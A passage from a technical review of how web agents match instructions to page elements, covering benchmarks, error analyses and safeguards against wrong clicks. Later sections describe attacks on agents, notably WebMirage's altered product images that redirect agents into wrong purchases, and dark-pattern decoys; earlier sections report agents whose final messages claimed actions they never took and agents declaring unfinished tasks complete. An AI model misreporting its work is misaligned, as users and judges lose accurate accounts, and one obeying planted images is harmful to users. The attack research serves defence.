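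The failures in *TimeWarp* are the hardest to sort by cause. A model that fails on the oldest encyclopedia may have overlooked the search box, never scrolled down to it, or found it and typed a title that the strict search rejected. Only the first is a failure of matching. To tell these failures apart, a test would have to record the correct element for every step on every version and allow for several correct routes.

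Semantic matching seems to survive changes in appearance and code fairly well when the target keeps a clear name and the model receives text. New routes and new rules of interaction cause larger losses, and choosing better among the listed elements would only partly prevent them.

The models in these tests are also behind the current ones. *TimeWarp* used small open models for its comparisons, and *StressWeb* used models from 2025. *SkillShift-Bench* appeared in October 2026, but it tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are also from 2025. Today's best models would probably score higher on the clean sites. It is less certain that their scores would drop less after a change, because newer models were not always more robust in *StressWeb*. There, o4-mini scored higher than the more recent GPT-5.2 in all seven conditions.

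## Does matching work on sites the model has not seen?

A redesigned site usually keeps its functions and much of its vocabulary, but an unfamiliar site may name and arrange everything differently, so the model can rely only on the page and its general knowledge of websites. Researchers have tested matching on unfamiliar sites since 2018, first with single commands on home pages and later with whole tasks on live sites.

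### Single commands on unfamiliar home pages

Pasupat and colleagues suggested that plain-language commands could work across websites, and the way they split their data let them test part of this claim. They used 70% of their commands for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test, with no page in more than one group. Because each page was a website's home page, the final test used sites the models had not seen in training.

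The study compared three models. The simplest treats the command as a search query and picks the element whose words best match it. Rare words count for more than common ones, and words from attributes such as the id count a third as much as visible text. The second, an embedding model, turns the command and each element into lists of numbers and learns to give matching pairs a high score, so it can connect different words with similar meanings. The third, an alignment model, compares every word of the command with every word of the element before calculating a score.

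The researchers also retrained the two learned models without some of their information:

| Model | Full information | No text | No attributes | No neighbouring elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word search | 36.6% | | | |
| Embedding | 56.1% | 23.6% | 55.4% | 58.9% |
| Alignment | 50.7% | 15.9% | 48.5% | 50.7% |

The models could choose any visible element, so 56% is far above chance, but it is far too low for unattended use. Some errors were harmless, because a page may have several "Sign In" buttons and only one counted as correct.

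Leaving out attributes lowered scores by only 0.6 and 2.2 points, while leaving out the text lowered them by more than 30, although Pasupat and colleagues call attributes important. This reliance on text is encouraging for use across sites, because developers choose ids and class names freely but have to write labels that visitors understand.

The experiment had no comparison group of familiar sites, so it could not show how much accuracy the models lost on new ones.

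### New tasks, new sites and new fields

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) measured that loss in *Mind2Web*. Their dataset, which Zhang and colleagues later turned into Selenium scripts, contains 2,350 tasks on 137 websites from 31 fields, such as air travel and restaurants. A task takes 7.3 actions on average. Each task description states only the goal, such as finding out tomorrow's weather in New York, so the model has to work out the next step as well as find the element for it.

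The researchers trained models on 1,009 of the tasks and kept the rest for three tests. The first had new tasks on websites from the training set. The second had tasks on new websites from the same broad areas as the training set, such as travel or shopping. The third had tasks from two areas, information and services, that the training set did not include.

Their system, MindAct, works in two stages much like Steward's. A small language model ranks the elements on the page and keeps the best 50. A larger one then chooses among them in groups of five, each with the option "none", until one element is left. Flan-T5 XL was the best of the trained models. The researchers also tried GPT-4 with three worked examples and no training on the dataset, but because of the cost they gave it only 50 tasks per test and ten candidates per step.

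| Test | Tasks | Element accuracy, Flan-T5 XL | Element accuracy, GPT-4 | Whole tasks completed, Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, known sites | 252 | 55.1% | 41.6% | 5.2% |
| New sites, known fields | 177 | 42.0% | 35.8% | 5.1% |
| New fields | 912 | 42.1% | 37.1% | 2.9% |

Flan-T5 XL scored 13 points lower on sites it had not seen, but its score did not drop further when those sites also came from a new field. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from differences in how websites are designed and operated, and much less from their subject matter. Hotel and government sites both have search boxes, filters and menus, and what a model learns about these on one kind of site seems to carry over to another.

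Most of the loss on new sites came from the final choice among the 50 candidates. The candidates included the target in 88.9% of steps on known sites and 85.3% on new ones. When the target was included, the larger model chose it about 62% of the time on known sites (0.551 / 0.889) and about 49% on new ones.

GPT-4 scored only five or six points lower on the unseen sites, which could be chance with 50 tasks per test. The older GPT-3.5 stayed near 20% in all three tests, partly because it chose "none" too often. Neither model had trained on the recordings, so neither had an advantage on the known sites. Flan-T5 XL had trained on the first group of sites, and much of its 13-point gap may come from that advantage, which a general model without this training would not have.

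All these accuracies are somewhat too low, for the same reason as Steward's. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which describes an agent trained on recorded office workflows, reports that correcting for such flaws raised element accuracy and task success by an average of 8%.

### Live sites and a check on inflated scores

An agent also cannot explore saved pages. If it clicks something the original worker did not click, there may be no saved page to show next. By early 2025, many developers had therefore moved to WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites, and some reported success rates of about 90%.

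Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) doubted these results and tested them in *An Illusion of Progress?* with a deliberately crude agent. It typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without clicking or typing anything on the site. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks without having to match any step to an element on the site.

They also found that WebVoyager's automatic judge inflated scores. The judge is a language model that takes the agent's closing message into account. These messages sometimes reported actions the agent had not taken, and the judge often accepted them as true.

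Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web as a stricter test after checking 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and finding that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions, less than two years after the dataset appeared. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The tasks include 83 easy ones (a person needs at most five steps), 143 medium (six to ten) and 74 hard (eleven or more). Each task starts on a given website, and the researchers told agents not to use Google. They left out sites with strong bot protection. The crude search agent solved only 22% of a sample of these tasks, and 3% of the hard ones.

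Six agents then attempted the tasks, and at least two people judged each run. Four of the agents, including SeeAct, from early 2024, completed between 28% and 31% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3%. Average success fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard.

Operator's failures suggest that recognising controls on an unfamiliar site was only part of the problem. In 57.7% of them, it had set a filter or sort order wrongly or not at all, for instance by choosing the wrong price range. Another 19.6% were navigation errors. A filter error can come from matching the wrong control, but the agent may also have found the right control and misread the task.

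### Scores in late 2026

Agents have improved greatly since then. Browser Use's agent, which completed 30% of the tasks in the 2025 study, now reaches 97%, according to the company's chief executive, Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.5% for a system built on Claude Opus 4.6.

A newer set of results is much lower. On December 2, 2026, the research institute Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2, which Wiggers (2026) describes in *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* as a family of visual web agents. *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), a French summary of the release by Le Fil IA, gives scores for the largest version and two other models.

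| System | Online-Mind2Web | Listed in |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in the ABP system | 90.5% | Steel.dev |
| MolmoWeb 2, 27 billion parameters | 75.3% | Le Fil IA |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 70.7% | Le Fil IA |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8% | Le Fil IA |

Claude Opus 4.6 appears twice, with scores almost 25 points apart, so the difference must come from the software around the model, the test conditions or the judge. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* points out that its ranking compares complete systems, including tools and rules of behaviour. An earlier comparison, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), kept the software constant by running 12 models in two standard set-ups. The best result was 42.3%, from GPT-5, well below what people had measured for Operator half a year before.

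The choice of judge can change a score by ten points. In the 2025 study, Operator scored 61.3% when people judged its runs and 71.8% when an automatic judge based on GPT-4o did. A judge based on o4-mini came closer, at 58.3%, and its verdicts matched the human ones on about 86% of all runs. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, therefore asks developers to use o4-mini and to withhold the agent's messages from the judge. Ai2 used a judge based on the newer GPT-6 Luna, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores that follow this rule.

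Scores depend even more on the choice of tasks. The same version of MolmoWeb 2 scores 94.2% on WebVoyager, 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web and 46.0% on Odysseys, which has complex browsing tasks. On ClawBench, which has everyday tasks on real websites, the headline figure for Claude, GPT and Gemini was 33% in September (机器之心, *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形*, 2026). The best agents can now carry out most ordinary tasks on popular sites without site-specific preparation, but the 97% figure does not apply to the web in general.

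### Pointing at text and icons

Pointing benchmarks come closer to isolating matching than whole tasks do, because whole tasks also involve planning. The model receives a screenshot and a description of one target, and must give a position inside the target's bounding box. ScreenSpot-V2 covers phones, desktop programs and websites, and reports separate results for text targets and icons. ScreenSpot-Pro is a harder test that uses professional software, such as technical drawing programs, whose screens are full of small symbols.

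*GroundAnything* (2026) tested many models on both, including its own model, also called GroundAnything. *GUI-Lens* (2026) adds results for GPT-5.5 using a method that crops the screenshot step by step around the likely target, and *MHVF* (2026) lists the corresponding score on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Model | Websites, text | Websites, icons | Professional software, all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |
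| GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens | 97.0% | 95.6% | 87.9% |
| GroundAnything | 94.9% | 95.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.6% | 89.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.7% | 79.3% | 26.6% |

On websites, the best models now match icons almost as accurately as text. For the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap is still more than 13 points. Icons have no words to compare with the description, but websites use the same few familiar symbols, such as the magnifying glass and the shopping cart.

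Professional software has many symbols of its own, and even GPT-6 Astra still finds text more reliably than icons there. In technical drawing programs, it found 95.4% of the text targets and 85.9% of the icons. In scientific programs, it found 94.4% and 87.3%. A smaller open model, described in *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), found 72.0% of the text targets across all the programs but only 32.9% of the icons, even after special training had doubled its icon score.

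Models have trouble with icons partly because icons are small. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) presents SPARK, a method that has a model inspect selected parts of the screen more closely before it answers. SPARK raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons in office programs from 35.8% to 67.9% without changing the model. The model must already have been able to interpret many of these icons, but could not make them out or locate them precisely on the full screen.

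These scores also depend on the set-up. *GroundAnything* reports 49.1% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on ScreenSpot-Pro, whereas *AutoGUIWorld* reports 31.7% for the same model and benchmark, so a difference of a few points between models from different papers means little. The choice of benchmark matters too. SPARK reached 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro but 44.7% on UI-Vision, another pointing benchmark.

The pointing scores are something of a best case for "open the account settings" on an unfamiliar site, because the description in such a test refers to a target that is visible on the screen. On layout B, the model would first have to decide to point at the user's picture.

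### What 98% per step means for a whole task

An agent with an element accuracy of 98% would still fail about one in three 20-step tasks because of a wrong match, if it could not correct mistakes. Errors compound over a web task as they do over a long script. With an accuracy of *p* per step, *n* independent steps all succeed with a probability of *p*ⁿ, and 0.98²⁰ is about 67%. This does not count errors in planning or typing.

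| Element accuracy | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

When element accuracy is already high, small gains therefore have a large effect on task success. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the error rate per step and increases the success rate on 20-step tasks from 67% to 82%. Completing 90% of these tasks would require an accuracy of about 99.5%.

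Real tasks do not follow the formula exactly. On the new sites in *Mind2Web*, Flan-T5 XL got both the element and the action right in 38.9% of steps. Over 7.3 steps, the formula predicts that it would complete about 0.1% of the tasks, but it completed 5.1%. The likely reason is that errors cluster, which an average over all steps does not show. A model can get every step of a short, easy task right and still fail repeatedly on other tasks.

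On live sites, an agent can also notice a mistake and go back. Xue and colleagues saw Operator recheck a task's requirements and correct filters it had missed, but this made it slow, and it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed. On ten-step tasks, an agent that made no corrections would need 99.7% accuracy per step to match Browser Use's 97%. The best score for pointing at text on websites, 98.3%, would give only about 84%. The comparison is loose because the systems and tests differ, but agents at the top of the ranking probably recover from many of their wrong clicks.

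The formula is more realistic when going back to the previous page cannot undo a wrong click, such as one that sends a message or submits an order. The formula also fits a guidance tool whose user follows every highlight without question.

### New to the test, but familiar from pretraining

A model can have already learned about a site that is missing from a benchmark's training set. Language models are first pretrained on huge amounts of text and often images, much of it from the web. This material may well include a popular site's pages, its help articles, and forum posts about where to find a certain setting. A model trained on these could go straight to the right menu from memory. That would look like successful matching on an unfamiliar site, but a small company could not use the result to predict how the same model would do on its internal booking system.

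The benchmarks above are poorly suited to ruling this out. Deng and colleagues chose websites that were popular in the United States, and Online-Mind2Web reused many of their tasks and added others on high-traffic sites. The tasks are also public. The OSU NLP Group asks developers not to train agents on them, but they could still end up in a large collection of web text. Further training can make a model more familiar with the sites. MolmoWeb 2 learned by attempting tasks on real websites, so its score measures performance on new sites only to the extent that the test sites differ from those it trained on.

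The oldest result gives the cleanest evidence on unseen sites, because the two learned models of Pasupat and colleagues had little to draw on beyond their own training pages. The embedding model started from GloVe, a published table of word vectors that reflects which words occur in similar contexts, such as "settings" and "preferences", but contains no website layouts. The embedding model's 56% accuracy is low by today's standards, but it comes from matching words to elements on pages the model had not seen.

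A model's familiarity with websites is a flaw in the test only when it is knowledge of one particular site, which is useless elsewhere. Semantic matching is supposed to draw on knowledge of conventions. For example, a model that knows that account functions often sit behind the user's picture in the top corner can use this on thousands of sites, including new ones. On a popular site, both kinds of knowledge lead to the same click, so the score cannot separate them.

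Sites built for a test avoid the second kind of knowledge. *StressWeb* tested agents from 2025 on generated websites, and they passed only about half of the checkpoints even before any disturbance. *TimeWarp* modelled its sites on famous ones, so it rules out prior knowledge less fully. *ComponentBench* also used new pages, and models given the accessibility tree completed nearly all of its short tasks with menus and other navigation controls. These results suggest that models can recognise ordinary, well-labelled controls on a page they have never seen, but that longer tasks on new sites are considerably harder.

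Models have probably seen less of specialised software than of public websites, because much of it sits behind a login, where the programs that collect training text cannot easily reach it. Steel.dev lists a healthcare benchmark by Stanford's Shah Lab, Stanford Healthcare and Kinetic Systems on which the leading systems, based on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, score 51.9%, far below the best results on Online-Mind2Web. Unfamiliar screens may be one reason, but medical tasks may also be longer or demand more expert knowledge, so the gap does not measure the effect of familiarity.

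Pasupat and colleagues kept only pages in English, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their websites are mostly in English and used in the United States. A current model will have no trouble connecting "account settings" with the German "Einstellungen", but sites in other countries can also differ in layout, usual icons and the order of steps. A high score on American shopping and travel sites is therefore only indirect evidence of how well matching works on those sites.

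To measure directly how much of a model's success on popular sites comes from having seen them before, researchers would need pairs of sites with the same functions and equally difficult tasks. One site in each pair would be well known, and the other would be newly built with its own layout and labels. The difference in element accuracy between the two would show the size of the effect.

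## Why does a model pick the wrong element?

A model can choose only from what the program gives it, and the program must then turn that choice into a click, so mistakes can arise before, during or after the choice. The examples below come from a made-up account page where customers manage their orders and delivery addresses.

### The target is not on the list

Suppose the model receives this list:

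```
Step: delete the account.

1  button  "Edit address"
2  button  "Delete address"
3  button  "Advanced"
```

If the site has a delete button in a closed section that "Advanced" opens, the right answer is 3. If the site closes accounts only by phone, the right answer is "none", at least after checking under "Advanced". The list is the same in both cases. A model that picks the closest wording chooses "Delete address" and removes an address the customer wanted to keep.

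A filter can cause the same problem when the target is in plain view. For example, Steward's filter would drop this container, which works as a button only because of a separate script:

```html
<div class="x7f3q">Close my account</div>
```

Models often pick something even when nothing fits. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, compared two ways for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to give its answer. When the model had to describe the element itself, 34% of its actions were invalid because they referred to something that wasn't on the page. When it picked from a numbered list of possible actions, only 2% were invalid, but the researchers found that it made arbitrary choices when it was unsure. A program can easily detect a reference to a missing element, but an arbitrary choice from the list looks like any other answer.

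Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, found a similar tendency in SeeAct, a 2024 web agent. SeeAct divides a long page into sections and asks the model about each one separately. The model should answer "none" for every section without a suitable element. Given the elements as a text list, it proposed an action in an average of 3.9 out of five sections. SeeAct then used another request to pick the best proposal, and the accuracy of that choice fell from 73.1% with two proposals to 56.0% with four.

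Hidden targets also cause trouble for newer models. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) had six agents carry out the same tasks on normal and altered versions of websites. When the change blocked the obvious path, for example by hiding the target, the agents failed on average 34% of the tasks they had completed on the normal site. Part of this is chance, because they also completed some tasks they had failed on the normal site. Their overall success rate on these tasks fell by only about seven percentage points.

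### The list does not tell elements apart

On the made-up page, the addresses are in a table with an "Edit" button in every row:

```html
<tr><td>Home</td><td><button>Edit</button></td></tr>
<tr><td>Work</td><td><button>Edit</button></td></tr>
```

For example, a table might list two addresses, each with an "Edit" button. A visitor finds the button for the work address by reading along its row. If the program lists only the buttons, the model receives two identical entries and has to guess. Adding the row's text to each entry prevents this but makes the list longer. The program can also send a screenshot with numbered marks, but then the model has to read the right number in a crowded table.

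Each row might also have a button with a picture of a bin:

```html
<button><svg>...</svg></button>
```

The `svg` tag contains a drawing. The button has no text, so the program lists it with an empty name. For the step "remove the work address", a model without a screenshot may choose "Edit" because it is the only button in the row with a name. The developer could fix this by adding `aria-label="Delete"`. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) points out that the right words may also belong to a neighbouring element.

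A third difficulty arises when one clickable element contains another:

```html
<div role="link">
  Work, 12 Mill Lane
  <button>Make default</button>
</div>
```

A model may pick the wrong element when a button sits inside a clickable container. For example, a container might hold the address "Work, 12 Mill Lane" and a "Make default" button. Clicking the container opens the address, while clicking the button makes it the default. Many programs count all the text inside an element as its own, so the container's text becomes "Work, 12 Mill Lane Make default". That text shares more words with the step "make the work address the default" than the button's text does, so the model may choose the container.

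### The page or the site has changed

Suppose the program has numbered the "Edit" buttons for the home and work addresses as 1 and 2. While the model is answering, the page finishes loading and a third address appears at the top. The model answers 2 for the work address. If the program now clicks the second "Edit" button on the page, it opens the home address. If the program had written the numbers into the page's code and the page had then replaced the numbered buttons, the program would find no match, which is safer.

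*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how late loading, reordered results or layout shifts can give the same number to a different element. PageGuide reads the page again after every confirmed action, but this doesn't cover changes between the reading and the model's answer.

The written step can also be out of date. Suppose the old site had an "Archive" button that took a finished order off the list. The new site calls this button "Hide" and uses "Archive" for a link to old invoices:

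```
Step: click "Archive" next to the order.

1  button  "Hide"
2  link    "Archive"
```

"Hide" does what the customer wants, but "Archive" matches the wording of the step more closely. A more capable model would not necessarily do better, because neither the step nor the list of elements includes the old meaning of "Archive". If the step were "take the order off the list without deleting it", the model would have good reason to choose "Hide".

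### Which causes affect selectors

The table shows how a selector written for the same target would do in each case.

| Cause | Effect on a selector |
|---|---|
| Same label in every row | Affects selectors based on the label or on counting; one that starts from the word "Work" in the row still finds the right button |
| Target hidden | Most selectors still match it, but the click normally fails |
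| Target absent | The selector usually finds nothing; one that counts elements may return a neighbour |
| Target dropped by the filter | None, because a selector searches the whole DOM |
| Icon without a name | None for an id; a role-and-name locator cannot find the button |
| Container chosen instead of the control | Possible, but the author makes this choice once and can notice the mistake in the first test |
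| Outdated numbering | Affects selectors that count elements; an id is safe unless the page reassigns it |
| Step written for another version | The same problem as an outdated selector, which often finds nothing |

Of these causes, only the filter never affects a selector. In most other cases, a carefully written selector either finds the target or stops with an error, while a model may return the nearest element. Similo, which doesn't use a language model, made the same kind of mistake when it chose "Sign Up Free" instead of "Join".

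### A wrong plan or a wrong match

At each step, an agent decides what to do next and then looks for the element that matches. Suppose a user wants to change a phone number. If the agent decides to look in the order history and clicks "Orders", it has planned the wrong step but found the right element for it. If it correctly decides to open the account settings but clicks "Sign out", the error is in the matching. To tell these errors apart, one has to know what the agent intended as well as what it clicked.

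A wrong plan can also affect the candidate list. In one failed run of Prune4Web, which filters elements by weighted keywords, Zhang and colleagues found that the planning model set the wrong goal on the used-car site CarMax. The system then filtered the page for that goal at each later step, so better matching could not have made the task succeed.

SeeAct made it possible to measure the two kinds of error separately. Its model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, received a screenshot and described the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a rental site. A separate stage then had to find the element. Zheng and colleagues compared three automatic methods for this stage with people, who identified the element the model had described but did not correct its plan.

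The researchers used 30 tasks from each of the three Mind2Web test groups. The table shows the share of steps with the right element and action:

| How the element was found | New tasks | New sites | New fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model states the element's text and type, and a program searches for them | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| The model reads a number on a marked screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
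| The model chooses from a text list | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| A person finds the element | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

When a person, instead of the best automatic method, matched GPT-4V's descriptions to page elements, the score rose by 20 to 32 points. Matching errors therefore caused between a third and a half of the failed steps. In the remaining failures, GPT-4V described a wrong action, or one that differed from the recorded solution but might have worked just as well.

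On live websites, where any route to the goal counted, the agent completed 34 of 90 tasks with automatic matching and 46 when a person found the elements for it. The gap was larger for longer tasks. The other 44 tasks failed even with this help, so planning was at least as big a problem as matching.

Zheng and colleagues also examined 100 steps in which GPT-4V described the right action but gave the wrong number on the marked screenshot. In 54 of them, the target had no mark, and the model made up a number instead of answering that none applied. In the other 46, it recognised the marked element but gave it the wrong number. Current models locate elements in screenshots far more precisely, so the second error is probably much rarer today. That precision would not solve the first error, which occurs because the program did not mark the target.

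Researchers still disagree about whether planning or matching is the main difficulty. *From Grounding to Planning* (2024), which also used Mind2Web, concludes that planning causes most of the performance loss and that current techniques can handle matching. Aghzal and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion two years later. When they gave models correct plans based on experts' notes for 104 tasks on live sites, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%.

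Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers separate planning from execution. Plans in the later study averaged three steps but took about seven actions to carry out. One step was to limit a search to Audi cars built between 1992 and 2015, which can involve several menus and text boxes. The model had to plan these smaller actions itself, and the study counts any mistake in them as a failure of execution. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, which can happen when the model matches the wrong element or repeats an action that has already failed.

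An agent can also fail after choosing the right element. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared the steps that two agents planned with the actions they performed, and found agreement of 89.9% and 82.5%. Some steps differed because the model did not write its answer in the required format. If this happened too often, the agent stopped, even though it had identified the right element.

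### What error analyses count

Röder and colleagues also classified the errors that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, made with an improved version of SeeAct on 168 recorded steps:

| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| A reasonable action that differed from the recorded one | 39.2% |
| Faulty reasoning about the task or page | 21.5% |
| Confusion between similar elements | 20.3% |
| Filters used differently or in another order | 11.4% |
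| A suspected mistake in the benchmark itself | 7.6% |

Only the second and third categories, together 41.8% of the total, are clearly the model's mistakes. Almost half of these involved similar elements, as in the example with two "Edit" buttons. The researchers blame the shortened HTML, which often left out the details that distinguished the elements. The percentages are consistent with a total of only 79 errors, so the exact shares are uncertain.

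GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74% for listing relevant elements to 70% for naming the next target, 63% after matching that description to an element in the code, and 54% after the final choice between sections of the page. Matching and the final choice together lowered accuracy by 16 points. An agent that receives the whole page at once doesn't need the final choice.

Newer analyses attribute a much larger share of failures to matching. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites while receiving changing images from the user's point of view. An automatic judge looked for the main cause of each of 604 failed runs by four models, and a person handled unclear cases. In one of the three settings, 90.2% of failures came from the agent failing to match the user's description or image to a suitable item on the site.

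In another setting, where the request could change during the task, this accounted for half of the failures of Kimi and Qwen3.5-27B. For the other two models, Terra and DeepSeek, the largest category was pursuing the wrong target, for example because the user had since changed the request. These figures cover more than the choice of an element to click, because a "suitable item" can be a product as well as a button.

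*DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work in desktop programs, attributes 97% to 98% of the failures of open models to grounding. GPT-4o also failed mainly for this reason, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed more often because of errors in their code, commands or reasoning. The comparison is unfair to the open models because they received only screenshots in this analysis, while the others also received the accessibility tree.

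In *ComponentBench*, by contrast, wrong targets caused a much smaller share of the failures, probably because its short tasks mostly involve operating a single control. The share also depends on how well the model does everything else. If a model fails only two tasks out of 100 and picks the wrong element in both, wrong targets cause all its failures, even though the model rarely makes this mistake.

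### Decoys and manipulative design

The errors described so far can happen on pages whose developers meant no harm. Other pages contain elements that resemble the target or make the wrong choice attractive. Yin and colleagues tested some of these, including phishing emails, decoy entries, and labels that no longer lined up with their text boxes. They ran the websites on their own servers and counted a task as successful only if the stored data was correct at the end.

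| | Success on the normal site | Success with misleading elements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.5% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.8% | 15.5% |
| People, first attempt | 80.0% | 66.7% |

Convincing decoys are evidently hard for people as well as agents. The agents lost between 14 and 35 points. People, who did a smaller selection of the tasks, lost 13 points, or 16 when they repeated each task immediately afterwards. Practice reduced their loss from disturbances in general from 10 points to 6, but it didn't help with the decoys.

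These percentages are for whole tasks, so an agent may have failed for reasons other than choosing the decoy. Across all kinds of disturbance, 75% of these six agents' classified failures ended with the agent declaring the task finished when a required change was missing.

A site's owner can also mislead visitors without fake elements by using "dark patterns", which are designs that steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a ticket shop might offer a large button marked "Continue with insurance" and a small grey link marked "Continue without". If the agent's step is "continue to payment", both the button and the link match, but the button is easier to find in a screenshot. The model has to infer that the user never asked for insurance.

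An agent misled by a dark pattern may complete the task and still harm the user. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a test of web agents on pages with dark patterns, therefore records separately whether the agent reached the user's goal and whether the pattern worked. An agent that buys the right ticket with unwanted insurance counts as both successful and manipulated. The researchers also removed the pattern from each page they had generated and reran the task to separate the pattern's effect from the agent's ordinary mistakes.

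*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) notes that dark patterns often wear people down with repeated requests for consent. An agent may instead give in because a pop-up with a large "Accept" button blocks its target. Even ordinary pop-ups lowered agents' scores in *StressWeb*. Nguyen and colleagues cite tests in which agents made unintended purchases or clicked deceptive "Download" buttons that exposed personal information.

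### Altered images

A picture can also cause an agent that uses screenshots to choose the wrong element. In October 2026, Han and colleagues presented WebMirage, a method for testing whether a slightly altered image can make an agent choose the element it belongs to. The researchers limited themselves to changing one image on the page, because someone who sells through an online shop can usually upload a product picture but cannot change the shop's code.

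Researchers tested four agent set-ups on 2,250 tasks, such as choosing a product, a tutor or a place to stay, across 13 public websites and a test shop. They replaced the images only in their own browser, so no customer or seller saw the changes. They used only tasks in which the agent normally chose an element other than the intended one, and counted a success only if the browser clicked the intended element.

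WebMirage redirected the agents in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier method, which also used images, and between 5% and 10% for persuasive instructions in the page's text. With SeeAct, the agents chose the element WebMirage steered them toward in 90.0% of cases and completed the wrong purchase or booking in 86.9%.

These results show a worst case, because the researchers had full access to the agents' code and models while preparing the images. An outsider would not have that access for most commercial agents. The models were also small or medium-sized open ones, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Images prepared for one model worked 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives of that model, but only 5% to 24% of the time on models from other families. The study did not cover agents that answer with coordinates.

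None of the defences the researchers tried solved the problem. Three existing protections for web agents, which look for suspicious text, inconsistent image descriptions or risky actions, lowered the success rate by at most 5.4 points. Blurring every product picture lowered it to 82.5%. Adding strong noise to the pictures lowered it to 45.7%, but the agents' accuracy on unaltered pages then fell from 100% to 58.5%. (The starting value is 100% because the researchers had selected tasks that the agents could do.)

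Replacing the simple labels on the candidate list with random codes was the most effective defence. In SeeAct's shopping tasks, it reduced the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy on unaltered pages also fell, from 100% to 15.9%, evidently because the models had trouble using the codes. Han and colleagues suggest that training could restore the accuracy, but it is unclear whether the protection would last.

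### How exposed selectors are

A script that looks for `#settings-link` compares ids and ignores everything else on the page, so an urgent notice, a large green button or an altered picture cannot change which element it finds. For the same reason, it cannot detect when something is wrong. If the element with that id is now labelled "Delete account", the script still clicks it, whereas a model might detect that the label does not fit the step.

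Anyone who controls the page's code can redirect a selector by moving the id to another element. They can also leave the id in place and change the link's address. They can misdirect a role-and-name locator by renaming the real "Settings" link and giving its old name to a decoy.

People who only supply content to a page have less influence, though they can still affect selectors that count elements. A script that always takes the first search result picks whichever seller is at the top, and on many sites sellers can pay for that position. For a step like "choose the best desk lamp under $40", a selector can apply only a crude rule like this. A model can compare the products, but it has to use the sellers' descriptions and pictures, so sellers can influence its choice.

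## Can a wrong match be caught before it does harm?

A script stops before it clicks if its selector matches nothing. With semantic matching, the model may return a plausible but wrong element, and the program carries on. If a customer on the made-up account page asked the program to delete their account, it could click "Delete address", confirm the deletion and report that the account is gone. No error message would appear, and the customer might not notice until a parcel failed to arrive.

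A program can try to catch a wrong match before the click by letting the model answer that no element fits, measuring how uncertain the choice is, or showing the chosen element to a person and waiting for approval. After the click, it can check whether the page changed as expected.

### Letting the model answer "none"

Models rarely abstain, or answer that no element fits, unless prompted to. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) notes that programs for finding elements often return a position even when the target is absent. For example, they may point to the top right corner for a close button because close buttons are usually there. The system in the report turns video tutorials into training examples, so later models would learn to repeat any such mistake. It therefore has a model search for the target, then re-examine the screen with a prompt telling it to assume the target is probably missing.

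In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents stop when they should. They took screenshots from Android apps with matching instructions, then had language models rewrite some of the instructions so that they no longer matched the screen. One rewritten instruction asks the agent to click the red button when every button on the screen is blue. The correct response is to stop and report the problem. The test included 1,800 possible instructions and 874 that the screen contradicted. The researchers then repeated it with a prompt that told the agents to check first whether the instruction was possible.

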